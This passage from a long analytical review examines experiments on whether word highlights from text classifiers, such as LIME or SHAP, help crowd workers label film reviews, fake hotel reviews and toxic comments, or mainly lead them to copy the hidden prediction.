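Here p is again the classifier's accuracy. The difference is zero when w is one half, so "perfect calibration" means repeating half of the classifier's mistakes. With a classifier that is 87% accurate, a worker who labelled every film review correctly would have a coefficient of about 0.44, which would count as unwarranted distrust on Miller's scale.

The coefficient for random words on books is also puzzling. It is 0.673, far below the 0.946 for plain text, even though random words carry no information about the classifier's prediction. The random words came from a separate experiment, and a gap this large suggests that the coefficient can change between runs for reasons unrelated to trust.

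### Better reading or agreement with a hidden prediction

The coefficient is more useful for calculating other figures. Multiplying a published rate by the average time gives the information per review, which can be used to calculate the share of film reviews on which workers agreed with the hidden prediction. That share is roughly 74% without highlights, 81% with LIME words and 87% with covariance words. Combining these figures with the workers' accuracy gives w and its counterpart c, the share of the classifier's correct labels that workers also gave.

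| Display on film reviews | c (estimated) | w (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 80% | 34% |
| LIME words | 86% | 48% |
| Covariance words | 91% | 61% |

The estimates assume that the classifier was right on 87% of the reviews in the experiment, as it was on the full test set. If the true figure was 85% or 90%, w would change by a few points and the pattern would stay the same.

With the highlights, workers matched a larger share of the classifier's correct predictions (c), but the share of wrong predictions they matched (w) rose even more. If the highlights had improved their judgement, w would have fallen. On reviews that the classifier got wrong, workers' accuracy fell from about 66% to 39%. Their overall accuracy still rose because such reviews were rare. With covariance words, they gained about 10 points of overall accuracy by matching more correct predictions and lost about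 3.5 by matching more wrong ones, a net gain of 6.5 points, as in the published table.

Label leakage could produce this pattern, since both methods chose words for the predicted class. A worker who glanced at "wonderful" and "perfect" and clicked "positive" was in effect copying a classifier that was 87% accurate, which would help workers who were 78% accurate by themselves. But workers could also produce the pattern without guessing that there was a prediction. Someone who reads only the text around the coloured words will make the same mistakes as a classifier that relies on those words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

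Even with the better highlights, workers were less accurate than the classifier alone, by about 2.5 points on films and 20 on books, so neither task shows complementary performance. The book task is somewhat better evidence for the highlights in one respect, because the trust coefficient hardly changed. Workers' labels became more informative about the truth by nearly the same proportion as about the predictions. But the classifier is right 86% of the time, so most of what a worker learns about the truth is also information about the predictions, and vice versa.

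The pattern did not hold in an experiment where people could see the prediction. *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, a summary by Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt of their 2020 follow-up, describes 200 people who classified short texts as positive or negative with the system's prediction visible. Some of them also saw highlighted words, a confidence score or both. The extra information made people follow the system less often, and they made more mistakes as a result. One reason was that people tended to reject correct predictions shown with low confidence scores. The summary does not separate the effect of the words from that of the scores.

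### Highlighted passages instead of weighted words

If workers follow highlights, the quality of the highlights should matter a great deal. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied that quality. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight whether a scientific abstract described a study of adults over 60, whether it described a study of technology for online social interaction, and whether an Amazon review was about a book.

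The highlights came from workers rather than from a classifier's weights. In a first round, workers answered the questions and marked the passages that justified their answers. Two researchers then graded each passage as helpful for reaching the right answer, potentially misleading or neither. In the second round, other workers saw the texts either plain or with passages highlighted. In four conditions, the share of texts with useful highlights was 0%, 33%, 66% or 100%. A further condition merged the passages that several people had marked for the same text, with stronger colour where more of them overlapped.

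This round produced 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers. Workers who saw useful highlights were not significantly more accurate than those who saw plain text. For the question about older adults, median accuracy was 78% with useful highlights on every text and 67% with none, but the difference could have been due to chance. The medians were equal for the other two questions, at 67% for technology and 94% for books. Workers did worse with poor highlights in some conditions. On the Amazon reviews, those who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts did significantly worse than every other group.

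The effect is larger for individual texts with misleading highlights. Ramírez and colleagues report it for the technology question as an F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that workers find, and has a maximum of 1. Workers with plain text scored 0.72. Where the highlighted passage was misleading, the score fell to 0.55 among workers whose other highlights were mostly useful, and to 0.18 among those whose other highlights were mostly useless. Passages graded "good" raised it only slightly, to between 0.73 and 0.74. Misleading passages may have turned up more often in difficult texts, so the texts themselves may explain some of the drop, but it is much larger than the gain from good passages.

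Some highlights did save time, however. On the Amazon reviews, useful highlights cut the median decision time from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. On the technology question, nearly every kind of highlighting saved time. The workers whose highlights were all useless were the fastest, at 18.5 seconds compared with 32.5 for plain text. The researchers suspect that these workers soon noticed the highlights were useless and looked elsewhere in the text. If so, workers can learn to ignore consistently bad highlights, which makes them less of a nuisance than a mix of good and bad ones. Highlights saved almost no time on the question about older adults, where scanning for an age is already quick.

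A second experiment made the work more demanding by using long abstracts and either longer pages or more pages. Useful highlights appeared on 83% of the texts. Median accuracy was 67% with or without highlights, but the median time with highlights was 44% lower for longer pages and 34% lower for more pages. Highlights also made workers more likely to take part. When each page held six long abstracts, 41% of the workers assigned to the highlighted version went ahead with the task, compared with 23% for plain text. Higher participation is useful to an employer, but it complicates the comparison of accuracy, because the few who accepted the plain version may have been unusually committed.

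The third experiment used two text-summarising programs and one question-answering program to choose which passages to highlight. Between 18% and 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question, and none of the programs improved accuracy.

These results may not apply directly to word weights, for several reasons. A passage keeps words in context, so "not good" stays together. People chose most of the passages with the worker's question in mind, and a person can mark a reason for answering "no" that has no counterpart in a list of heavily weighted words. The grading of the passages also relied on the correct answers, which are unknown in real labelling work. Still, a classifier that is right 87% of the time probably supplies helpful words for most texts and misleading ones for some, which is similar to the mixture in the 83% condition. Ramírez and colleagues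 found that workers given such a mixture saved time but did not become more accurate. This is consistent with the faster decisions on film reviews in the 2019 experiment, but it does not support the idea that the extra accuracy there came from better reading.

*Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (2019), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes the public data, which include 27,711 individual judgments from 1,851 workers, the passages and their grades. Readers can therefore count how often a misleading highlight changed a worker's answer, instead of back-calculating it as they must for the film reviews.

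### Later tests

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), the closest re-test on film reviews, found the opposite, although Schmidt and Biessmann co-wrote it. The study used the neural model BERT, which was 92% accurate, and highlighted 10% of each text. It chose the words with SHAP, which scores a word by how much the model's output changes, on average, when the word is added to different subsets of the others. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka were 87% accurate with plain text and 80% accurate with highlighted words, and took about the same time with each. A third group, who saw whole sentences highlighted up to the same 10% limit, were 84% accurate.

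Each worker labelled 50 reviews, so these numbers come from only 15 workers with plain text and 13 with highlighted words. Three workers clicking at random in the second group could have produced the whole difference. The significance test (p = 0.001 across the three groups) cannot rule this out because it assumes the 2,150 labels are independent. On a harder task, judging whether a long Wikipedia article was promotional, accuracy was almost the same with plain text (62%) and highlighted words (61%), but the workers with highlighted words took over a third longer.

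If the fall in accuracy on film reviews is real, the difference from 2019 may be due to how people were reading. The Toloka workers spent about 42 seconds per review, long enough to read most of it. Their unaided accuracy was already close to the model's, so highlights could help them little, and the roughly two dozen words highlighted across a typical review may have distracted them. The Mechanical Turk workers spent nine seconds and saw three coloured words. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the time available or the number of highlighted words within one experiment on these reviews.

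Bhan and colleagues repeated the basic design in 2023 with 100 employees of a data science consulting firm, who each labelled 100 texts as positive or negative reviews or by film genre. The researchers coloured words using LIME, SHAP, a neural classifier's attention values, or a random generator. They used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which favoured the real highlights. Accuracy on reviews was 95% to 96% with every method, including random colouring. On the two genre tasks, where there was more room to improve, the real highlights ranged from 3 points below random colouring to 3 points above it. The clearest gains were in speed. With the attention-based colours, people answered 0.7 seconds faster than with random colours on reviews and 1.4 seconds faster on one of the genre tasks. The experiment had no plain-text condition, so it cannot show whether any colouring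 was better than none.

Selecting only correctly classified texts also hides the drawbacks of highlights. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) examined texts that a neural classifier got wrong. Workers' accuracy dropped significantly for every method of choosing words, and showing more words did not necessarily help. With five words from each news item, workers reached 50% accuracy under the best method.

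Two experiments had better results with highlights designed for the question workers had to answer. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) tested whether highlights helped bilingual crowd workers find small differences in meaning between a sentence and its translation. The highlights marked the pair of phrases whose removal would make the two sentences most alike according to a model. Workers labelled the differences better with them, though the improvement was significant only at a lenient threshold (p = 0.1). *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 271 crowd workers on deciding which of three news articles a summary came from. The prediction was not hidden in this experiment, since all workers saw the model's similarity score for each article. Workers were less accurate with SHAP word highlights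 added than with the scores alone. They were faster and more accurate with highlights on the parts of each article that matched details in the summary.

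## Experiments on fake hotel reviews

Spotting a fake hotel review is much harder than telling whether a film review is favourable. Workers who see only the text do about as well as chance, while a linear classifier labels almost 90% of reviews correctly. If a classifier's top-weighted words can teach people something they don't know, they should improve workers' accuracy a lot on this task. But workers can also become much more accurate just by copying the classifier.

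### The task

The 1,600 reviews cover 20 hotels in Chicago. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), a later experiment on the same collection, reports that the workers who wrote the 800 fake reviews had seen only the hotel's name and website. Lai and Tan trained their support vector machine on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for testing.

Each worker used only one kind of display and could take part only once, so nobody carried knowledge from one display to another. Workers practised on three reviews, learning the correct answer after each, and then labelled 20 more without feedback. Eighty workers used each display, which gave 1,600 labels per display, or five for each test review.

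Someone who sees "superb" highlighted in a film review can read the sentence and decide whether it is praise, but a reader who notices every "my" in a hotel review still cannot confirm from the text that the writer never stayed at the hotel. *Dissenting Explanations* therefore treats the highlighted words as arguments for a label, not proof of it.

The task is also artificial. Lai and Tan warn against expecting the same accuracy from programs that look for deception in general. For example, a dishonest reviewer could copy a genuine review word for word, and no program could then tell the two apart by their text.

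### Accuracy with nine displays

Lai and Tan compared nine displays. Some highlighted words without showing which label they supported, either in a single shade of blue or as a "heatmap" with darker shades for more heavily weighted words. Two displays instead showed a pair of similar reviews from the training set, one genuine and one deceptive. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), gives the figures for all nine. Lai and Tan measured agreement only where workers could see the predicted label.

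| Display | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement when classifier was right | Agreement when classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| Similar reviews | 54.4% | – | – | – |
| Ten words, one shade | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Ten words, heatmap | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Predicted label | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
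| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Highlighted words alone improved workers' accuracy a little. Compared with plain text, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher with the single shade (p = 0.006) and 6.5 points higher with the heatmap (p < 0.001), or about one extra correct answer in 20 reviews. The heatmap was not significantly better than the single shade (p = 0.335), although graded shading had helped people in visual search.

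Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain might not have occurred without the practice reviews. One of them was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my". A worker explained afterwards, "I tried to match the pattern from the example," having noticed that "my" and "I" were most common in deceptive reviews. That pattern is real in this collection, but to learn it the worker needed an example with a known label as well as the highlights.

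No group saw random words highlighted without a predicted label, so the experiment cannot show whether the choice of words mattered or whether highlighting any words would have made people read more carefully.

An exit survey asked workers whether the hints had influenced their decisions. Among workers who saw both the label and the heatmap, those who found the hints useful were 77.6% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the others. Among workers who saw only highlighted words or only the label, those who found the hints useful were no more accurate than the rest.

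### How much of the gain came from following the classifier

Adding the heatmap to the predicted label raised accuracy by 10.6 points, from 61.9% to 72.5%. It raised agreement even more, by 14.3 points.

The two totals are enough to estimate how often workers followed the classifier when it was right (c) and when it was wrong (w). Both accuracy and agreement count the correct predictions that workers followed. They differ only in how they treat wrong predictions, so adding the two totals isolates c and subtracting them isolates w. With a classifier that is 87% accurate, the label and heatmap give:

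c = (0.725 + 0.787 − 0.13) / (2 × 0.87) = 0.794

w = ½ × (1 + (0.787 − 0.725) / 0.13) = 0.738

By this calculation, workers followed about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones, close to the 79.4% and 74.1% in Lai and Tan's chart. The results for the other four displays with a label are also within one percentage point of the published figures.

Workers who saw only the predicted label followed 65.1% of the correct predictions and 60.0% of the wrong ones. Adding the heatmap raised both figures by about 14 points. The classifier is right 87% of the time, so following it 14 points more often, whether it is right or wrong, should raise accuracy by about 10.5 points, which is nearly the whole gain. Workers could already tell right predictions from wrong ones slightly better than chance, and the heatmap did not improve that ability.

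These splits are less precise than the totals. Only about 208 of the 1,600 labels for each display were for reviews that the classifier got wrong, so w could easily be off by several points. There is no sign of a large improvement in judgement, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

These workers are also a real example of the contradiction that Guo and colleagues describe. They seem to rely too much on the labels, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of them.

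Telling workers that the classifier was about 87% accurate worked at least as well as showing them the heatmap. Workers who were told the accuracy followed slightly more of the correct labels and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan nevertheless suggest that the heatmap may be preferable, because it leaves workers more independent of the prediction. The agreement figures give little support for this, since workers followed the classifier 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 79.6% with the accuracy statement.

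### Random words are persuasive too

Adding a heatmap of randomly chosen words to the predicted label raised workers' agreement with the label from 64.4% to 73.4%, even though the words gave them no reason to believe it. This was nearly two-thirds of the increase that the real heatmap produced. Workers apparently found a label more convincing when it came with something that looked like a reason.

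Workers still agreed with the classifier more often when shown real words than random ones, by 5.3 points (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan take this difference as evidence that people can extract valuable information from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. The separate results for correct and wrong predictions suggest a less favourable interpretation. Compared with random words, real words increased agreement by 4.9 points when the prediction was correct, but by 8.2 points when it was wrong. Accuracy still rose by 3.2 points because wrong predictions were rare. Workers may well have recognised that the real words fitted the prediction better, but this did not help them notice when the prediction was wrong.

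This effect is expected when a heatmap accurately explains a wrong prediction. If a genuine review contains "my" and "Chicago" several times, the classifier may label it deceptive, and the heatmap will highlight those words, which fit the prediction even though it is wrong.

The researchers got a similar effect when they gave further groups a false figure for the classifier's accuracy. Workers who were told it was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, followed it 74.5% of the time, again far more often than workers who saw only the label. With a longer statement that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell to 66.8%, not significantly different from the rate with the label alone. Plainer wording largely removed the increase, so at least some of it came from people misunderstanding a percentage.

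### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake

The practice reviews had suggested that workers needed help interpreting the words. In their 2020 study, Lai and colleagues tried to provide this help with short tutorials. They first watched 16 engineering graduate students work through a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews while thinking aloud.

Some students read a list of guidelines that the researchers had compiled from scientific papers on fake reviews. According to the list, deceptive reviews tend to:

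- mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband, a business trip or a vacation
- use more emotional language, more verbs and more superlatives
- give fewer concrete details, especially about space and location

Other students studied ten example reviews with words highlighted in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine". A third group had both the guidelines and the examples.

All eight students who had read the guidelines remembered and used a few of the rules. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the words suggested that a review was deceptive or genuine, and the same student complained that they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason".

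The word "Chicago" suggests a fake review because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of places in it. Colouring the word does not explain this, and a reader who doesn't know the reason cannot tell when the rule stops applying. Lai and colleagues give the example of a review of a New York hotel, where "Chicago" might be part of a specific comparison by someone who has stayed in both cities. The classifier would still count the word as evidence of deception, but a person who understood the pattern could correct the mistake.

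Some students invented explanations to make the words easier to remember. One independently worked out that a review was suspicious because it contained nothing specific, which is close to the published guidelines. Another decided that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. The sixteen students, most of them computer scientists, were not a representative sample of crowd workers, but workers in the later experiments made similar comments. One wrote that they could not understand why the words had been chosen.

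### Tutorials without further help

Lai and colleagues then ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 480 workers divided equally among six conditions. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, workers took a tutorial and then labelled 20 reviews as plain text. If the tutorial included examples, they guessed the label of each one before seeing the true label, the classifier's prediction and the signed highlights. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the ten examples. One, SP-LIME, picks reviews that together cover as many important words as possible. Another, based on spaced repetition from education research, favours sets of reviews in which important words recur after a gap.

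| Tutorial | Accuracy | Workers who called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Examples covering many words | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Examples with spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Spaced repetition and guidelines | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random examples led to significantly higher accuracy than no tutorial. The researchers had predicted that examples would work better than guidelines, that carefully selected examples would work better than random ones, and that spaced repetition with guidelines would work best. None of these predictions held. Workers gave the lowest rating to the random examples, which led to the highest accuracy, although the differences in accuracy between tutorials were not significant.

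A gain of three to six points is small, but it is some of the clearest evidence of learning in this line of research. Workers saw no predicted label or coloured words while they labelled, so they could not have been copying, and what they learned in the tutorial must have helped them judge the text. Weights were not essential, since written guidelines that described patterns did as well as any set of highlighted examples.

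Workers without a tutorial were 54.6% accurate here, compared with 51.1% for the plain-text group in 2019, even though the 2019 group had practised on three reviews. Differences of a few percentage points between separate experiments may therefore be due only to chance or a different pool of workers.

### Unsigned and signed highlights

The second experiment tested help during labelling. All workers first took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced repetition. Each worker then labelled 20 reviews with one of six levels of help. Each of the last three levels added something to the one before it.

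| Help while labelling | Accuracy | Agreement when classifier was right | Agreement when classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | – | – |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Signed highlights and label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

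Workers with unsigned highlights were 2.6 points less accurate than those with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Unsigned highlights had helped in the 2019 experiment, but workers who saw them were about equally accurate in both studies, at 57.6% and 57.8%. The comparison groups differed, as only the second study's had taken a full tutorial. Perhaps the 2019 highlights helped workers pick up patterns that a tutorial teaches anyway, although comparisons between separate experiments can only suggest this.

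Signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points over no help (p < 0.001). They also raised accuracy significantly more than unsigned highlights did, even though both displays highlight the same ten words in each review. Workers took about seven minutes for the 20 reviews with or without signed highlights.

Adding the predicted label to signed highlights did not significantly improve workers' accuracy, and neither did adding guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy. Lai and colleagues view this favourably because workers can do well without being told the classifier's prediction, and so keep more control over the decision. However, workers may have already been able to infer the prediction from the highlight colours.

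The researchers also counted the workers who labelled more of their 20 reviews correctly than the classifier did. In the four groups with signed highlights, 26 of 320 workers (8.1%) did so, compared with 2 of 480 (0.4%) in the first experiment, where nobody had help while labelling. The researchers see this difference as a hopeful sign that people and AI together might do better than AI alone.

Luck could explain much of it, though. With only twenty reviews to label, a worker could beat the classifier by happening to disagree with it when it was wrong. If every worker followed correct and wrong predictions at roughly the rates in the table, a rough calculation suggests that about 5% of them, or some 15 of the 320, would still beat the classifier by chance. Even in the best group, the average worker was about 12 points less accurate than the classifier, far from complementary performance.

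### Words from a stronger classifier

In the third experiment, Lai and colleagues tested whether words from a more accurate model would help people more. BERT, a neural language model, was 90.9% accurate on the test reviews, compared with 86.3% for this study's support vector machine. The researchers chose BERT's top ten words using either LIME, which gives each word a sign, or the model's attention values, which reflect how much the network draws on each word when it processes the text. Attention values cannot be negative, so the attention highlights were unsigned.

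Half the workers first studied ten examples explained with the same kind of highlights, and half had no tutorial. Nobody saw the predicted label.

| Source of the words | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy after tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, signed | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT with LIME, signed | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT attention, unsigned | 54.1% | 58.2% |

Workers were more accurate with words from the weaker, linear classifier than with BERT's LIME words, by about five percentage points before the workers were trained and about eight afterward. The differences between the three sources of words were all statistically significant, as was the benefit of the tutorial.

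One explanation is that a linear classifier's words are easier to learn. Each word has a single weight, so "my" is red wherever it appears. LIME fits a new small model to every review, so a word's importance or even its colour can change from one review to the next. Lai and colleagues note earlier evidence that the important words of a support vector machine vary less across reviews, which would give workers more practice with each word.

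Another explanation, which doesn't involve learning, is that LIME only approximates BERT. Its ten approximate scores may be a poorer guide to BERT's prediction than a linear classifier's ten actual weights are to that classifier's prediction. Workers who followed the majority colour would then choose BERT's label less often, and so make more mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often the majority colour matched each classifier's prediction.

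The attention display adds little to this question because it comes from a different method than the other displays and also has no signs. Its poor result may be another failure of unsigned highlights.

### Learning patterns or counting colours

Workers with signed highlights were about 71% to 73% accurate after a tutorial. They could have learned what fake reviews look like, or they could have answered based on whether a review contained more red or more green. The second method amounts to guessing the classifier's hidden prediction, which is right 86% of the time.

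Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, distinguish the information an explanation carries by itself from the further information it may help a person extract from the text. A worker could count the highlights of each colour with the words blanked out, but would have to read the review to apply the lesson that invented reviews lack concrete detail.

The strongest evidence that workers counted colours is that unsigned highlights did not help them. The workers in that group had just studied ten reviews in which colours and a written note showed which class each word favoured. If they had learned this, they should have recognised "my" or "Chicago" as a sign of deception when it appeared in blue. They did no better than workers with plain text. Restoring the red and green raised accuracy by 13 points, which suggests that workers had not memorised each word's direction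 and needed the display to show it. Adding the label had only a small effect, which also suggests counting, since workers who counted colours would learn little from the label.

In the third experiment, a tutorial raised accuracy with the support vector machine's signed words from 64.1% to 72.8%. This gain could come from learning or from greater reliance on the colours. Learning would explain why accuracy rose even though the colours carried the same information with or without the tutorial, and counting them takes no training. But the tutorial also gave workers a reason to rely on the colours, because the classifier happened to be right about all ten example reviews. A worker who learned only that the colours were reliable would also have improved. A tutorial that included some of the classifier's mistakes would have been a better test, and probably better training too.

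Another result also suggests that workers learned. After the tutorial, workers who saw signed highlights and the label followed 77.5% of the correct predictions and 61.1% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16 points. With unsigned highlights and the label in 2019, the gap was only five points. The workers who took the tutorial were apparently better at telling when the classifier was wrong, which we would expect if they understood the patterns behind its predictions.

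Workers could also produce this gap by counting the highlighted words of each colour. A linear classifier's mistakes tend to be close calls, where the evidence for the two classes nearly balances, so the highlights in those reviews will often be a mixture of red and green. A worker who accepts the label when one colour dominates and hesitates when the colours are mixed will reject more of the wrong predictions, without knowing anything about hotel reviews. This would still help an employer who wants accurate labels, but the benefit would come from information about the classifier's uncertainty, which a confidence score could convey just as well.

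Workers probably both learned to judge the reviews and used the colours as a substitute for the hidden label, but the evidence suggests they mainly did the second. In the tutorial experiment, learning raised accuracy by three to six points when workers had nothing to copy. Adding signed highlights to a tutorial raised it by about ten more points, and most of that gain disappeared when the same words were highlighted without signs.

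A direct test of whether reading the words helps would hide them from one group and show only the pattern of red and green. If that group were as accurate as workers who could read the reviews, the text would have added nothing to accuracy. Researchers have also tested how well people understand the classifier by asking them to edit these reviews to change its output, a task where copying the label doesn't help.

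A later experiment with a similar design, reported in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), was inconclusive. Workers first took a test of ten hotel reviews, then studied ten others in a tutorial that showed the correct answers, the predictions and explanations. Finally, they judged reviews they had seen before, with explanations but no predictions, and did better than on the first test. The improvement could have come from the tutorial, the explanations on the screen or seeing the same reviews again.

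### When the classifier is wrong half the time

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a support vector machine on the hotel reviews, and it was 86% accurate. They removed the advantage of copying its predictions by selecting 24 reviews for the experiment, half of which it classified correctly and half incorrectly. A worker who followed every prediction would therefore score 50%.

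The 302 participants came from Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. They labelled each review, saw the classifier's prediction and then confirmed or changed their answer. One group saw the prediction alone, another saw it with words coloured by LIME, and a third received written reasons from a chatbot. Nobody learned how accurate the classifier was.

Haduong and Smith measured how often workers corrected a wrong first answer after receiving correct advice and kept a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Under ordinary conditions, workers who saw coloured words made fewer useful corrections than workers who saw only the prediction. An earlier experiment with a similar interface, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, found the opposite. The disagreement may not mean much, because the type of explanation did not significantly predict useful corrections in Haduong and Smith's statistical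 model.

Haduong and Smith suggest that the coloured words made the classifier look less credible. In one review, LIME marked "is" as a sign that the writer was genuine, which makes little sense to a reader. 24 participants said they looked at grammar, typing errors and punctuation, and 23 looked at how specific the review was. People may discount good advice along with bad if the highlighted words are unrelated to the clues they consider relevant.

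When workers could lose 80 cents for a wrong answer, those with coloured words made more useful corrections than they did without the penalty, but no more than workers who had seen only the prediction. When a bonus depended on answering within 30 seconds, workers took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30. The group with coloured words then made fewer useful corrections and gave up more of its correct first answers. One participant admitted to simply going with the AI's decision in the timed rounds. Crowd workers often hurry because they earn more per hour that way, so the timed condition may be closer to ordinary labelling work than the untimed one.

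## Experiments with a classifier no better than the workers

On the hotel reviews, workers gained mostly by following a classifier that was far more accurate than they were. Two research groups picked texts on which the classifier was about as accurate as people, or less accurate, and tested whether highlights still helped.

### What copying can achieve

Suppose a worker replaces a randomly chosen share s of his or her own answers with the classifier's predictions. If h is the worker's accuracy alone and p is the classifier's, then:

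accuracy = (1 − s) × h + s × p

On the hotel reviews, workers were about 51% accurate and the classifier was 87% accurate, so copying the classifier's answer one time in ten added 3.6 points to the workers' accuracy. Copying doesn't change accuracy when the classifier is only as accurate as the workers, and lowers it when the classifier is worse.

This is consistent with the earlier result that accuracy rises when c and w, the shares of the classifier's correct and wrong labels that a worker also gives, rise by the same amount. If the worker is already good at the task, copying raises w more than c. Suppose the worker and the classifier are both 84% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. Without copying, c is 84% and w is 16%. Copying a quarter of the predictions raises c to 88% and w to 37%, and accuracy stays at 84%.

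Workers could still become much more accurate by judging better when to trust the classifier. In this example, the worker and the classifier are both wrong on only about 3% of the texts, so a worker who always knew whose answer to use would be about 97% accurate. Highlights should help here if they expose bad reasons for the classifier's answers.

### Toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) argued in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* that explanations are useful only if they help people overturn a model's mistakes more often than they lead people to disregard its correct predictions. They pointed out that in Lai and Tan's experiment, a display could raise accuracy a lot just by persuading workers to agree with the model.

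The researchers used comments by Wikipedia editors. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so workers had to predict what share of other people would call it toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The researchers offered four answers instead of two to make the task harder and leave more room for improvement. To establish the true answers, they had 54 other workers rate each comment.

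The classifier was a neural network that labeled 86% of ordinary comments correctly. The researchers picked 96 comments on which it did much worse. They took equal numbers from the four classes and chose the comments so that the classifier was right on half of them, according to an older set of ratings from about ten people per comment. It was right on only 37.5% according to the new ratings. Unaided workers were right on 54.4%, so following this classifier more often would make them less accurate.

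The 480 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 48 comments and earned $1.25 plus 5 cents per correct answer. The researchers told workers who saw predictions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

The three kinds of highlights were all red. "Full" highlights marked every passage that the network treated as toxic, "partial" highlights marked only the passage that best supported its prediction, and "keyword" highlights marked single words with large weights in a separate logistic regression. Eighty workers used each display.

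| Display | Accuracy | Agreement | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
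| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |
| Classifier alone | 37.5% | – | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

Accuracy stayed between 51% and 54%, and none of the tested differences was significant. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But every group that received help scored slightly lower than the group that received none.

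Seeing the prediction raised agreement by about ten points. Copying 18% of the predictions at random would produce the same rise and, by the formula above, an accuracy of 51.3%. Workers' actual accuracy was 52.5%, so they may have been slightly selective about what they copied, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither accuracy nor agreement, although on the hotel reviews highlights had made workers much more likely to accept the predicted label. The warning may have made workers sceptical here, or people may be harder to persuade on a question where they have their own opinions.

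Highlights did change the kinds of mistakes people made. Without a prediction, full highlights raised the share of toxic comments that workers missed from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004) and cut false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). Carton and colleagues suggest that workers concentrated on the highlighted passages and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. The network also highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as nontoxic, so the toxic comments it missed looked harmless. With the prediction visible, highlights tended to make workers agree less with "toxic" predictions and more with "nontoxic" ones, as workers were more inclined to question the evidence they were shown than a lack of evidence.

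If about half the comments were toxic, as in the older ratings, these two changes nearly cancel out in the overall error rate. They would still matter to a website where missing abuse is worse than flagging a harmless remark. The researchers advise that showing no highlights may sometimes be better if time is not a concern.

The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Full highlights saved almost 2 seconds per comment, whereas seeing a prediction added 1.7 seconds, presumably because workers had to reconcile it with their own opinion. After the researchers excluded 22 workers with unusually low accuracy, the time saved by highlights was still significant (p = 0.041), but the delay from predictions no longer quite was (p = 0.067).

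Carton and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why accuracy did not improve: the hard part of the task may be predicting how many people would take offence, rather than finding the offensive words. A reader can see the word "morons" without help, and colouring it red doesn't help them predict how others would react. On the hotel reviews, the classifier's words at least gave workers information they lacked.

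### Keywords from a different model

The keyword display comes closest to showing a linear classifier's top-weighted words. The researchers trained a logistic regression on single words from the same collection of comments and used its weights to decide which words were toxic. The display marked these words in red regardless of context.

However, the prediction beside the comment came from the neural network, so the red words could conflict with it. For example, an insult could be marked red in a comment that the network classified as harmless. The red words marked insults but did not explain the network's prediction for that comment.

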